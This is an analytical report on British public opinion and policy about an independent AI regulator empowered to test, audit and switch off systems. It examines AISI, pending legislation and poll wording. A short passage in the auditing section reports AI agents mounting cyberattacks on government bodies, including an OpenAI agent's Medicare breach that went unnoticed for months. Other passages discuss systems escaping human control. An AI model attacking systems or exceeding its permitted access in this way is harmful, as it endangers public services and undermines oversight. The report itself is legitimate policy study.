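# Public opinion on an independent UK AI regulator with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems

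## The proposed regulator and the current law

Britain has no dedicated regulator for artificial intelligence. Campaigners, researchers and politicians have proposed an independent public body with legal powers to test AI systems, audit the companies behind them and switch off systems it judges unsafe. Some want a new body, while others want to turn the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, into a regulator. Pollsters have asked the British public about several versions of the idea, but they usually describe it in a sentence or two, which leaves much unspecified about who would hold the powers and how they could use them against a company based in California.

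For now, regulators whose main work is in other areas oversee AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 of them in February 2026. For example, the Information Commissioner can act when an AI system misuses personal data, because the Commissioner already regulates the use of such data. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which sums up an inquiry by MPs and peers, describes gaps earlier in a system's life. Existing law applies mainly once somebody uses a system, so responsibility usually falls on the user rather than the designer. No regulator can test a system before its release or stop a release that looks too dangerous. Regulators who gave evidence to the committee also warned that statutory powers (legally binding powers granted by an Act of Parliament)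 would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is nearly the opposite, with the expertise but not the powers. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. The specialists test the most advanced models, often before public release, to find out what the models can do and whether their safeguards work.

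AISI can test companies' models only with their agreement, and a company that refuses breaks no law. This weakness was visible in the autumn of 2026. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent the past few weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The government kept its access, at least for the time being, and AISI's scientists were by then evaluating models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers probably would not have needed weeks of diplomacy, some of it at a royal gathering in Scotland, if they had a legal right to that access.

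In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Narayan concluded that institutions with deep expertise matter as much as legislation. That is a fair point, but the comparison also supports the case for a regulator with legal powers, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI has no such right at AI companies.

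"Independent" has two meanings in this debate, and people confuse them. Narayan applies the word to AISI because its scientists do not work for the AI companies and need not rely on those companies' claims about their own products. Campaigners for a regulator generally also mean independent of ministers, which AISI is not. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, so ministers can rename, redirect or move it. In July 2026 the incoming government of Andy Burnham disbanded AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that this drew an urgent question in the Lords. When AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) four months later, its website still described the institute as "a research organisation" within the old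 department.

Parliament set out in law the duties of Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting and telecoms. Ministers do not decide its individual cases, and abolishing it would take another Act. An AI regulator modelled on Ofcom could make decisions that embarrassed the government or upset a company whose investment the government wanted.

### Testing, auditing and switching off

Testing means running trials on a model to see what it can do and how it fails, as AISI did in its evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon. With a statutory power to test, the regulator could require Google to supply the model by a set date and give testers whatever access they needed. Google would be breaking the law if it refused. If the results were bad, a regulator that could only test could publish a warning but couldn't force Google to act on it.

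An audit examines a company's records, its internal safety results, and whether the safeguards it has described are running. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, noted reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from American developers had mounted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. The Australian breach, by an OpenAI agent, took place in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November 2026 in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". An auditor with a right to see the company's incident logs might have uncovered that delay, which no test of the model would have revealed.

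The third power, switching off, means ordering a company to halt or withdraw a system. In the best-known example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after making changes. The model kept running for users elsewhere, and people in Italy could still reach it with software that disguised their location.

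A UK regulator would usually be dealing with foreign developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article on the website UnHerd, points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. A regulator could order a British data centre to shut down a system on its machines. If the model runs on servers abroad, the realistic option is to order the developer to stop offering the service to British customers or risk penalties. That would protect people from a product that gives dangerous medical advice, for example, but it would do much less against an autonomous system that attacks British infrastructure from abroad, which does not need British customers.

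Open-weight models are even harder to switch off. A model's weights are the numbers its training produced, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for download. Copies then exist on machines around the world that the developer cannot reach, so an order to the developer can at most stop further downloads from its own site. A regulator could still forbid a British hospital or bank to use the model, but it could not recall the copies. Narayan conceded part of this in October, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

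### Two years without an AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 general election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme for Parliament, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it named no AI bill and none followed.

In evidence published by UK Parliament, a critic of the government told a committee on 29 October 2025 that the government had reportedly delayed its consultation on the AI bill until the new year. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had described it as dealing with "tomorrow's models, not today's". *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in early December the technology minister effectively dismissed an overarching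 AI bill for the foreseeable future. The dismissal came within a day or so of a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, which indicated that the public wanted independent AI regulation.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, added to calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee of MPs and peers drew on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its proposed regulator would be a single independent body, set up by statute, that would write codes of practice, impose transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. Some uses of AI would be illegal. Others that carry a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance, so a system could be blocked before it was ever used.

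The committee's members worried about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions about them. They cited the profiling of prisoners, sexualised deepfakes, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. These concerns differ from those that dominate talk of kill switches, but a survey question about "unsafe" AI can cover either. A regulator built for the committee's concerns would spend much of its time on ordinary employers and public authorities, while one built to contain an uncontrollable system would deal mostly with a few foreign laboratories.

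The government had two months to reply. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, an account of the inquiry by the campaign group Privacy International.

Narayan had told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports that he argued Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), because it lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there. John Buyers, an AI specialist at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil suit from the owners, which falls short of a ban. Even if Narayan were right about building such systems in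 Britain, his argument does not cover systems built abroad and used in Britain.

He was firmer on 12 October, when he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included his message to developers, which was not legally binding at the time: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

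### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government did have a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already well advanced. It tightens the rules that protect essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, from cyberattack and disruption. It extends those rules to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' computer systems, and it requires companies to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it applies to firms that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are based.

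On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The article adds that the detail will come in secondary legislation (rules that ministers make later under an Act) after consultation with industry. Smith's account is more alarming. She says the new clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, and that politicians could impose sanctions on those who did not comply. The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause can have a narrow purpose and still give ministers wide powers whose limits they set later. Much of what a company would face, including the size of any penalty,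 would then depend on the later rules.

The clause applies to AI developers through their customers. Smith writes that if an energy company or a data centre relies on a model, even an open-weight one, the model and its developer could both come within the Bill as a critical supplier. She objects to the lack of scrutiny, since the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. She also argues that regulation already delays Britain's access to new models.

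The October clause covers testing, and auditing in the form of inspection. As Smith describes it, the clause contains no general power to switch a system off, and its sanctions punish a company for not cooperating rather than halt its model. It also gives the powers to the government, so people who tell a pollster that an independent regulator should test and audit AI have not endorsed this arrangement and might well dislike it.

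The nearest thing to a switch-off power came in an earlier batch of government amendments to the same Bill. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported in August that a senior minister would be able to order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable or remove products already installed. The government adapted the idea from powers it had used against Huawei equipment in 5G networks. Applied to AI, such an order would turn a system off only for the customers it covered, such as a hospital or a power station. This would work even for an open-weight model. The process would be far less open than a public regulator's, because ministers would not have to name the supplier or even send it a copy of the order.

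Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to go further. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) described his amendment in early September. It too would rely on the government, giving it emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres with them, when national security was at stake. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

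None of this was law at the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Burnham's international route

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed their letter to Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published it the next day. AISI has little authority beyond advising a prime minister in this way, and its directors cannot instruct a company.

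On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published a statement by Burnham titled "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

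The independent checks in that list resemble the testing and auditing that campaigners want. But a compact between governments would not by itself give any British body the right to carry them out. That would still take an Act of Parliament. In December 2026, Business Quarter reported in "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" that Burnham had indicated the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

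## Three readings of what the public wants

Burnham's plan to agree international principles first would leave Britain without a dedicated AI regulator for some time. Campaigners who object to the wait often cite polls, which have repeatedly found large majorities for stronger rules on AI. Even opponents of a big AI bill generally accept that those majorities exist, so the argument is about what they mean. People may want a new regulator, or they may want assurance that AI is safe and useful without minding much who provides it. Or they may have given the subject very little thought before a pollster asked.

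### A mandate that ministers are ignoring

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research group Diffusion and the campaign group ControlAI all believe that the public has clearly demanded regulation and that the government has failed to act. But they want regulation for different reasons and would probably design different regulators.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which grew out of the charitable Nuffield Foundation, is mainly concerned with fairness and accountability. In the opinion piece *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), an associate director of the institute, pointed out that the people who most expect AI to harm them also feel least able to influence how the country governs it. They include older people, people without higher education and people who lack confidence with technology. Most of the public also worries that ministers will put the technology sector's needs first. An independent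 regulator would give these people protection they cannot arrange for themselves, since a jobseeker rejected by software has no way to inspect it. Parker wants AI to be "safe before sale", which would put the burden of proof on the company.

Ministers usually reply that regulation slows adoption, but Parker argues that the lack of regulation is holding it back. Most GPs in a study by the Royal College of GPs and the Nuffield Trust saw weak oversight as a barrier to using AI. Many police forces have hesitated over newer biometric technology without clear rules, and major insurers want to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Organisations that buy AI cannot examine the models, so they carry risks that the developer understands better. Parker's argument is plausible, but it doesn't show the need for a new national regulator. A GP who worries about oversight might be satisfied with clear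 guidance from the bodies that already regulate medicine.

Diffusion's case is about corporate power. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) says the public expects the gains from AI to go to the rich and wants the government to step in, but does not trust it to do so. Stone explains this apparent contradiction by regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over those meant to control it. On this account, people think the government can act but is too close to the companies. The remedy would be a body independent of both, which Stone calls a "watchdog with statutory teeth".

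The evidence that people think industry has captured the state is weaker than the evidence that they distrust it. Stone supports the claim of capture with quotations from focus groups, and the most explicit ones come from an NHS clinician, a civil servant and a policy researcher, who are hardly typical voters. The survey question asked whether people trusted the government's ability to control AI, and somebody could answer no because they think ministers serve the industry or because they think the government is bad at running things. Stone allows for both elsewhere, writing that distrustful people see the state as captured, inept or too distant. A voter who thinks the state is inept has much less reason to welcome another public body than one who thinks it is captured.

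Stone also advises campaigners to avoid long arguments about what AI can do, which Stone thinks take up time and confuse people. Stone warns them against letting children's safety become the only acceptable ground for regulation, because companies could then accept age checks and content filters while escaping rules on copyright or workers' rights. Stone rightly labels such passages as interpretation, separate from the findings. But they also show that Diffusion has a stake in the answer, because its report is partly a guide for people who want stronger regulation and for their funders.

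ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, which it regards as a threat to human survival. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) claims a "public mandate" for targeted rules on the most capable systems, including a licensing regime, monitoring of large computing clusters, and turning AISI into a regulator. ControlAI would also prohibit systems that could break out of their environment or repeatedly improve themselves. These proposals follow from its fear that a system could escape human control. An order to withdraw the system afterwards might come too late, so the state would need to know who was building such a system and be able to refuse permission.

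In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI published the letter. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Banning one kind of AI is a different proposal from creating a regulator for all AI, so a signatory could support either without the other.

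Of the three organisations, ControlAI has the most direct interest in the poll results. It campaigned for a set of measures, commissioned YouGov to ask about them, and then presented the answers as a mandate. YouGov's sampling may be sound, but a campaign group has a strong incentive to describe its proposals attractively in a poll it commissions. The Ada Lovelace Institute also runs polls on policies it favours, but it has a broader research programme and is less committed to one law.

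The claim of a mandate rests on Labour's manifesto as well as on polls. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on a Labour news site, quotes the manifesto sentence promising binding regulation, which Parker also quotes. A party that won an election on a promise has some duty to keep it, however pollsters word their questions. But the sentence covers only a handful of companies and mentions no new regulator, so it supports ControlAI's narrow law better than the broad one that Parker seems to want. Stone writes that the manifesto also committed Labour to giving AISI a legal basis, but the quoted sentence doesn't include that commitment.

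### Trust through use, skills and targeted rules

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, starts from the same public unease but reaches a different conclusion. Its *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption", treats low trust as a problem largely because distrust keeps people from using AI that would help them. The paper says trust depends on confidence in the intentions behind a system and confidence that it works. Advertising cannot sustain either, but a patient who gets an appointment sooner because of AI, and who knows how to challenge a decision, has a reason to trust the system.

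The institute therefore wants the government to begin with uses that people care about, test them in real conditions and publish the results, including the failures. It also recommends training developed with employers and unions, and public events where people can meet those who work with AI. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) describes the aim as showing people that AI will "work for them, not happen to them".

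The institute would keep Britain's system of separate regulators for separate sectors and give them more money and expertise. It advises against a "big, all-encompassing" AI bill because problems as different as copyright and public safety need different treatment. It cites the Financial Conduct Authority, which has issued guidance on algorithmic trading but lacks the technical capacity to audit the AI systems that score millions of people for credit. The Authority already understands lending and mostly needs engineers, whereas a general AI regulator would have to learn how lending works.

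The paper does not oppose regulation. It says citizens expect the government to lead on oversight and do not want the industry to regulate itself. It also says ministers should fill gaps in existing law as well as deal with the risks of the most advanced models. A year earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper written after talks with industry, academics and civil society, recommended making AISI independent by law without giving it a regulator's powers. It said that a new regulator for the most advanced AI "may eventually be needed".

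The Tony Blair Institute's best argument against simply giving AISI enforcement powers is that companies may be more open with scientists who want to understand a model than with officials who can fine them for what they find. But the government has since had to spend weeks negotiating to keep AISI's access to new models, so goodwill has proved less dependable than the paper assumed. By July 2026 the institute seemed less keen on legislation. Its *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) called for "a more capable state, not simply new regulation" and criticised bans and moratoriums as blunt. The institute still wanted testing, audits and certification, and expected a market of specialist firms to provide some of this.

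Stone disputes the idea that experience will reassure people. *The UK AI Compass* found that some groups of heavy AI users are relaxed and others are deeply worried, and Stone concludes that many people are scared because they understand the technology. The Tony Blair Institute found that regular users were more positive, even after it allowed for differences such as age and income. These findings are compatible because users can be more positive on average while many of them remain anxious. Stone's own survey also found that people who had used AI were much more likely to be excited about it. Neither survey can show that using AI changes minds, since people who already trust it are more likely to try it. People can also enjoy using AI and still want a regulator.

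The institute wants faster adoption, so it has a reason to favour remedies that do not slow adoption. It has also received large donations from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments and AI companies. These interests do not show that the argument about the Financial Conduct Authority is wrong.

Narayan's position only partly overlaps with the institute's. Breese reported his refusal to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", but in those remarks he was talking about superintelligence and made no claim about what the public wants. According to Westminster Brief, he told the Commons in May 2026 that the government's approach combines expertise in AISI, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use.

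Narayan gave examples of targeted action in his October speech. He said he was proud of banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and of announcing a social media ban for under-16s. This approach lets ministers deal with a specific harm once they understand it, without first settling what a regulator for all of AI would do. But somebody usually has to suffer the harm before ministers notice it.

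Narayan has not ruled out going further. Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a written statement three weeks later, he said the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He should not be counted as an opponent of regulation in principle, but he belongs to a government that has tied its hopes for growth to AI and has not produced the law its party promised, so he has a political interest in showing that existing tools are enough. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* described him on his appointment as a former technology investor who also took the risks seriously. Transformer still expected an AI bill at that point.

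### The objection that polls overstate the demand

The remaining view is a methodological objection, and no organisation in the debate campaigns on it. On this view, the large majorities come partly from how surveys work. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, which researchers call acquiescence. The statements about AI are also often easy to agree with. Few respondents will object to making a product safe before its release, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them.

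People also give opinions on things they know little about. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered a view on it. More than half of Stone's respondents had no opinion of AISI, yet ControlAI's poll found a large majority for making it a regulator. The institute still had "Safety" in its name at the time, and some respondents may have been reacting to little more than that word.

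Then there is salience, or how high an issue ranks among people's stated concerns. Very few respondents in Stone's survey named AI. If hardly anyone will change their vote over an AI regulator, a government can agree with the polls and do nothing. Stone replies that AI affects people through issues they do care about, such as prices, jobs and the NHS. That may be true, but a voter who blames a supermarket for high prices will not necessarily blame ministers for failing to regulate its pricing software. A better reply is that low salience does not mean opposition. Most people never list food hygiene among the country's top issues, but they would still be angry if the government abolished the inspectors.

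Among survey researchers, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) come closest to this objection. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, they reviewed surveys from around the world and warned that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers. Few surveys used scientifically validated questions, and many people held mixed or inconsistent views. They still found that support for regulation consistently outweighed opposition, and they did not conclude that polls exaggerate the demand for it.

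One of the surveys they cite asked people to agree or disagree that AI regulation is *not* needed, and a large majority disagreed. This is awkward for the sceptics, because acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content) would have pushed people towards agreeing and so cannot explain the result. It could still inflate support in polls that ask whether people agree that regulation is needed.

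Stone argues that the finding must be robust because studies with different designs all support it. That is reasonable, but the studies do not all measure the same thing. Stone cites a survey series by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence of rising support for regulation. According to Parker, the question was whether laws and regulation would make people more comfortable with AI. Someone could say yes without strongly wanting a new law.

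### What would settle the disagreement

Pollsters could test the methodological objection by offering respondents a serious alternative and making it easy to say "don't know". The objection would be much weaker if a majority still supported the regulator, but if support fell sharply, campaigners could no longer justifiably call the matter settled.

Even firm support for regulation would leave open which body should act. Someone who wants "independent" oversight might mean a new watchdog, an AISI with legal powers, or the Financial Conduct Authority with more engineers. The last of these could satisfy the Tony Blair Institute but not ControlAI.

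It is also unclear which reasons persuade which voters. Parker, Stone and ControlAI can combine their supporters only if each group accepts, or at least doesn't mind, the others' reasons for wanting a regulator. Voters who want to curb billionaires may lose interest if the discussion moves to superintelligence, and those who fear superintelligence may see regulating hiring software as a distraction.

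Polls are worst at measuring what people would give up. Parker can point to a large majority who agreed that AI products should be held back until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". But the delay was hypothetical, and nobody had to say how long they would wait for a better cancer test or a cheaper service.

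## What the polls asked and how far the wording drives the answers

Pollsters have asked about several of the proposed powers separately, and between 71% and 89% of British adults gave a favourable answer, depending on the power and the question. Differences in sampling probably explain little of that range. The strongest sample is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute. Its 3,513 respondents came from a panel that NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes as "probability-based", meaning that NatCen, a research organisation, picks people at random and invites them to join. Interviewers telephoned 222 of them, including people who do not use the internet.

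YouGov, which surveys people who sign up to answer questions, collected the answers for ControlAI and for *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026). These volunteers might care more about public affairs than other people do, but the random sample produced one of the highest figures, so this difference is unlikely to explain the large majorities.

The table shows the main results by power. In every row but the last, the quoted words come from the commissioners' accounts of their polls, and the actual questions may have been worded slightly differently.

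| Power | Commissioner | Fieldwork and sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulation in general | Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by Parker | September 2025, 1,928 adults | How important it is that AI "is regulated independently" | 89% important, 1% "not at all" important |
| Testing | Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by Parker | September 2025, 1,928 adults | "mandatory safety testing" | 82% in favour |
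| Testing | ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 adults | "mandatory testing of advanced AI models by the AISI" | 82% support |
| Licensing | ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 adults | "a licensing regime" | 71% support |
| Stopping a product | Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | 25 October–24 November 2024, 3,513 adults | "stop the use of an AI product if it causes harm" | 88% important |
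| Halting a product | Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by Parker | September 2025, 1,928 adults | "halt their use and distribution if they are found to cause harm" | 89% in favour |
| Removing a product | Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by Parker | September 2025, 1,928 adults | "remove harmful tools from public access" | 85% in favour |
| Investigating, auditing and halting together | Diffusion, reported by Stone | 27 November–19 December 2025, 2,911 adults | Government powers to "investigate, audit, and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems", or trust in companies "to manage safety voluntarily" | 78% to 10%, 11% unsure |

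None of these questions covers auditing alone. Diffusion combined it with investigating and halting, so respondents who supported auditing but opposed halting had to accept or reject both. The separate item closest to auditing is a power to get safety information from developers, one of four powers in the survey by the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes.

Most of the highest figures come from questions about AI already described as harmful. In the September 2025 poll, 89% backed a power to halt harmful tools and 82% backed mandatory testing. Halting is the stronger power, but it applied only to products already found to cause harm, which few people would defend. Mandatory testing would also cover harmless products, including some that respondents use.

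A real regulator would usually have to decide whether a system was unsafe using evidence that the company disputed. It is unclear whether the 88% result shows support for that, because the Ada Lovelace Institute describes the power in two ways. In one passage, the regulator could stop a product that "causes harm", and in another, one "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm to the public". The first wording would cover a chatbot that had already given dangerous advice, but only the second would let a regulator block a model because of worrying test results, which matters most to people who fear the most advanced systems.

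### "Important", "support" and "prefer"

A question about importance gives opponents no obvious answer. Somebody who thinks a switch-off power would be a serious mistake can choose "not at all important", but that sounds more like indifference than opposition. People can also think it important that regulation is independent without wanting more regulation. They may mean only that ministers and companies should keep out of whatever regulation there is.

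The result also depends on which answers the pollster counts as important. The UK AI Compass has an example, though it isn't about a regulator. Stone asked how important it was for a person to oversee decisions that affect other people, and printed the answers in two charts. Each gives a net score, the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other. For the group Stone calls the Uncertain Middle, many of whom have no firm view of AI, the same answers give a net score of +28 in one chart and +55 in the other, because only the higher score counts "moderately important" as important.

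The 88% for stopping harmful products probably doesn't depend much on lukewarm answers like these. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, over 75% thought it "very important" for the government or independent regulators to have a set of safety powers.

"Support" is a clearer word, because people who dislike a proposal can oppose it. But if the proposal is vague, respondents may each be supporting a different version that they like. In ControlAI's poll, 87% supported a "safety regime for AI development" and 71% supported licensing. A safety regime could mean almost anything from a code of practice to a ban, while licensing implies that a company needs permission. A campaigner who cites the 87% as support for licensing overstates it by 16 points.

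ControlAI also reports that people preferred a "government-supervised framework designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current "unregulated approach". If the question used this or similar wording, it stated the framework's aim and encouraged respondents to assume that the framework would achieve it. It also implied that Britain had no AI regulation, although existing regulators already cover many uses of AI.

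People can strongly prefer one option to another without much liking the option they choose. Someone who prefers government powers to trusting companies may dislike both, and might no longer choose government powers if offered a third option.

### How much acquiescence could explain

Some people agree with survey statements because agreeing is quick, polite and easier than thinking of objections. In a 2010 review of research on question design, Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser put the average effect of this tendency, known as acquiescence, at about ten percentage points. Subtracting ten points from 89% would still leave 79%, but this is only a rough guide because the effect varies with the subject and the respondents.

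Leaving out the alternative may matter more. In an American example from the Pew Research Center's guide to writing survey questions, 55% agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose it when they could choose diplomacy instead. People's tendency to agree with statements put to them probably explains some of that 22-point fall, but many may also have agreed because they hadn't thought of diplomacy.

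Parker reports that only 38% of respondents in the September 2025 poll thought keeping pace with the rest of the world was worth lighter rules. People who agreed out of habit would have agreed with that too, which suggests that respondents were not agreeing with everything. Such acquiescence may have added to the majorities for regulation, but it is very unlikely to have created them.

### The forced choice on oversight

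Stone tried to avoid acquiescence by using forced choices, in which people pick between two opposing statements. On AI safety, 78% chose the statement that the government should have powers to investigate, audit and, if necessary, halt risky systems built by major technology firms. The other statement, chosen by 10%, was that leading AI companies should be trusted to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation.

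The 78% who preferred the government powers did not all feel equally strongly. Stone reports that 44% of respondents preferred them strongly and 20% moderately, so about 14% must have only leaned that way. Stone's text describes the whole 78% as people who "strongly" or "somewhat" prefer the powers, without separating out those who only leaned. Still, respondents with a strong preference for the powers outnumbered everyone who chose the companies by more than four to one, and most of that minority held its view weakly.

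A second set of charts shows a smaller lead than the 68 points between 78% and 10%. Stone gave respondents the same choice twice, the second time after giving them information about the favourability of AI companies. The lead was 57 points the first time and 62 the second. These charts may use different weights or leave out different respondents. With 12% unsure, a 57-point lead would mean roughly 72% to 15%, still a large majority against the voluntary approach. The five-point rise may be partly due to the information, or people may have become firmer in their views because they were answering for the second time. Everyone answered twice, so there was no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

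The label on this question is misleading. Stone lists it under "independent oversight" in the summary and "AISI Oversight" in the main chart, but neither statement mentions independence, a regulator or AISI. The powers belong to "the government", so a minister who could order audits and halt a system would satisfy the statement. The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also gives its powers to the government, so it is arguably closer to what the 78% chose than an independent watchdog would be.

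Stone calls each pair a genuine trade-off between two defensible positions. That is partly fair here, because the companies that build the most advanced models voluntarily submit them to AISI. But the statement was about trusting the companies to manage safety, and it left out AISI's scientists and the regulators that already oversee banks, medicines and personal data. Hardly anyone in the British debate wants to leave supervision to the companies alone. Stone's respondents could not choose the Tony Blair Institute's option, which is to fund existing regulators better.

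The size of the lead therefore partly reflects how unattractive the alternative was. In another pair of statements in the same survey, respondents chose between sharing anonymised NHS data with "trusted researchers and companies" to develop new treatments and keeping the data private. Privacy won by only seven points. The subjects are very different, so the comparison is loose, but it does show that respondents were not picking the protective answer automatically, which counts in Stone's favour. It also shows that the protective side's lead can be much smaller when the alternative offers something people want.

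A better test would compare the proposed regulator with the best version of the current system. One statement could describe a new independent regulator with powers to test, audit and switch off AI systems. The other could describe existing regulators with the same powers, each in its own field, and funding for the engineers they would need. Many of the 78% might still choose the new body, but some would probably choose the existing regulators, since both options would give somebody the power to stop an unsafe system.

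### The choice between laws and voluntary rules

The most lopsided result in the UK AI Compass comes from a similar question. Given two statements, 85% chose the one that called for "strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure" and added that voluntary guidelines were not enough. Another 10% chose the statement that companies could be trusted "to innovate responsibly" and that government should not stand in the way with more rules, and 6% were unsure.

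Stone summarises this as 85% wanting "stronger laws", but respondents chose a statement in favour of strong laws. This small difference matters when deciding whether Britain needs a new Act. Someone who thought existing law was already strong, and wanted the police and regulators to enforce it, could have chosen the first statement. So could someone who wanted only a ban on sexual deepfakes. Neither statement mentioned a regulator.

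Stone also says that 10% prefer to rely on voluntary guidelines. That phrase appeared only in the statement those people rejected, which included the claim that such guidelines "aren't enough". They chose trust in companies and no more rules, a more extreme position than backing guidelines that a government or an industry body might write. A milder alternative might have attracted more people.

Hardly anyone in Britain wants to leave AI safety to the companies' goodwill. The gap is 75 points, too wide for acquiescence or clumsy wording to plausibly account for most of it. A minister who opposed binding rules on principle would have very little public support. But this question doesn't show which regulator the public would choose or what powers they think it should have.

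### Three different results of 89%

Stone's claim that the large majorities are "not an artefact of how you ask the question" rests partly on the Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll. The poll is easy to misquote because three of its questions produced the same figure of 89%. These covered the importance of independent regulation, the power to halt harmful tools, and holding AI products back until companies have proved them safe.

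CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported "strong support (89%)" for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". Parker gives the result as 89% thinking it important that AI is regulated independently. The enforcement powers were in other questions, two of which drew less support, at 85% for removal and 82% for testing. The published percentages do not show how many respondents both called independent regulation important and supported these powers. The 89% therefore does not establish support for a regulator with enforcement powers, though most of those respondents may well want one.

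Stone cites the third 89% figure as showing that people put safety before speed "even if that means slowing development", but the original statement was about rolling out products. A company could spend years developing a model and still comply with that statement, as long as it released nothing until it had proved the model safe. Stone's version would suit campaigners who want to slow research at the leading companies, but respondents who agreed with the original had accepted only a delay in getting products.

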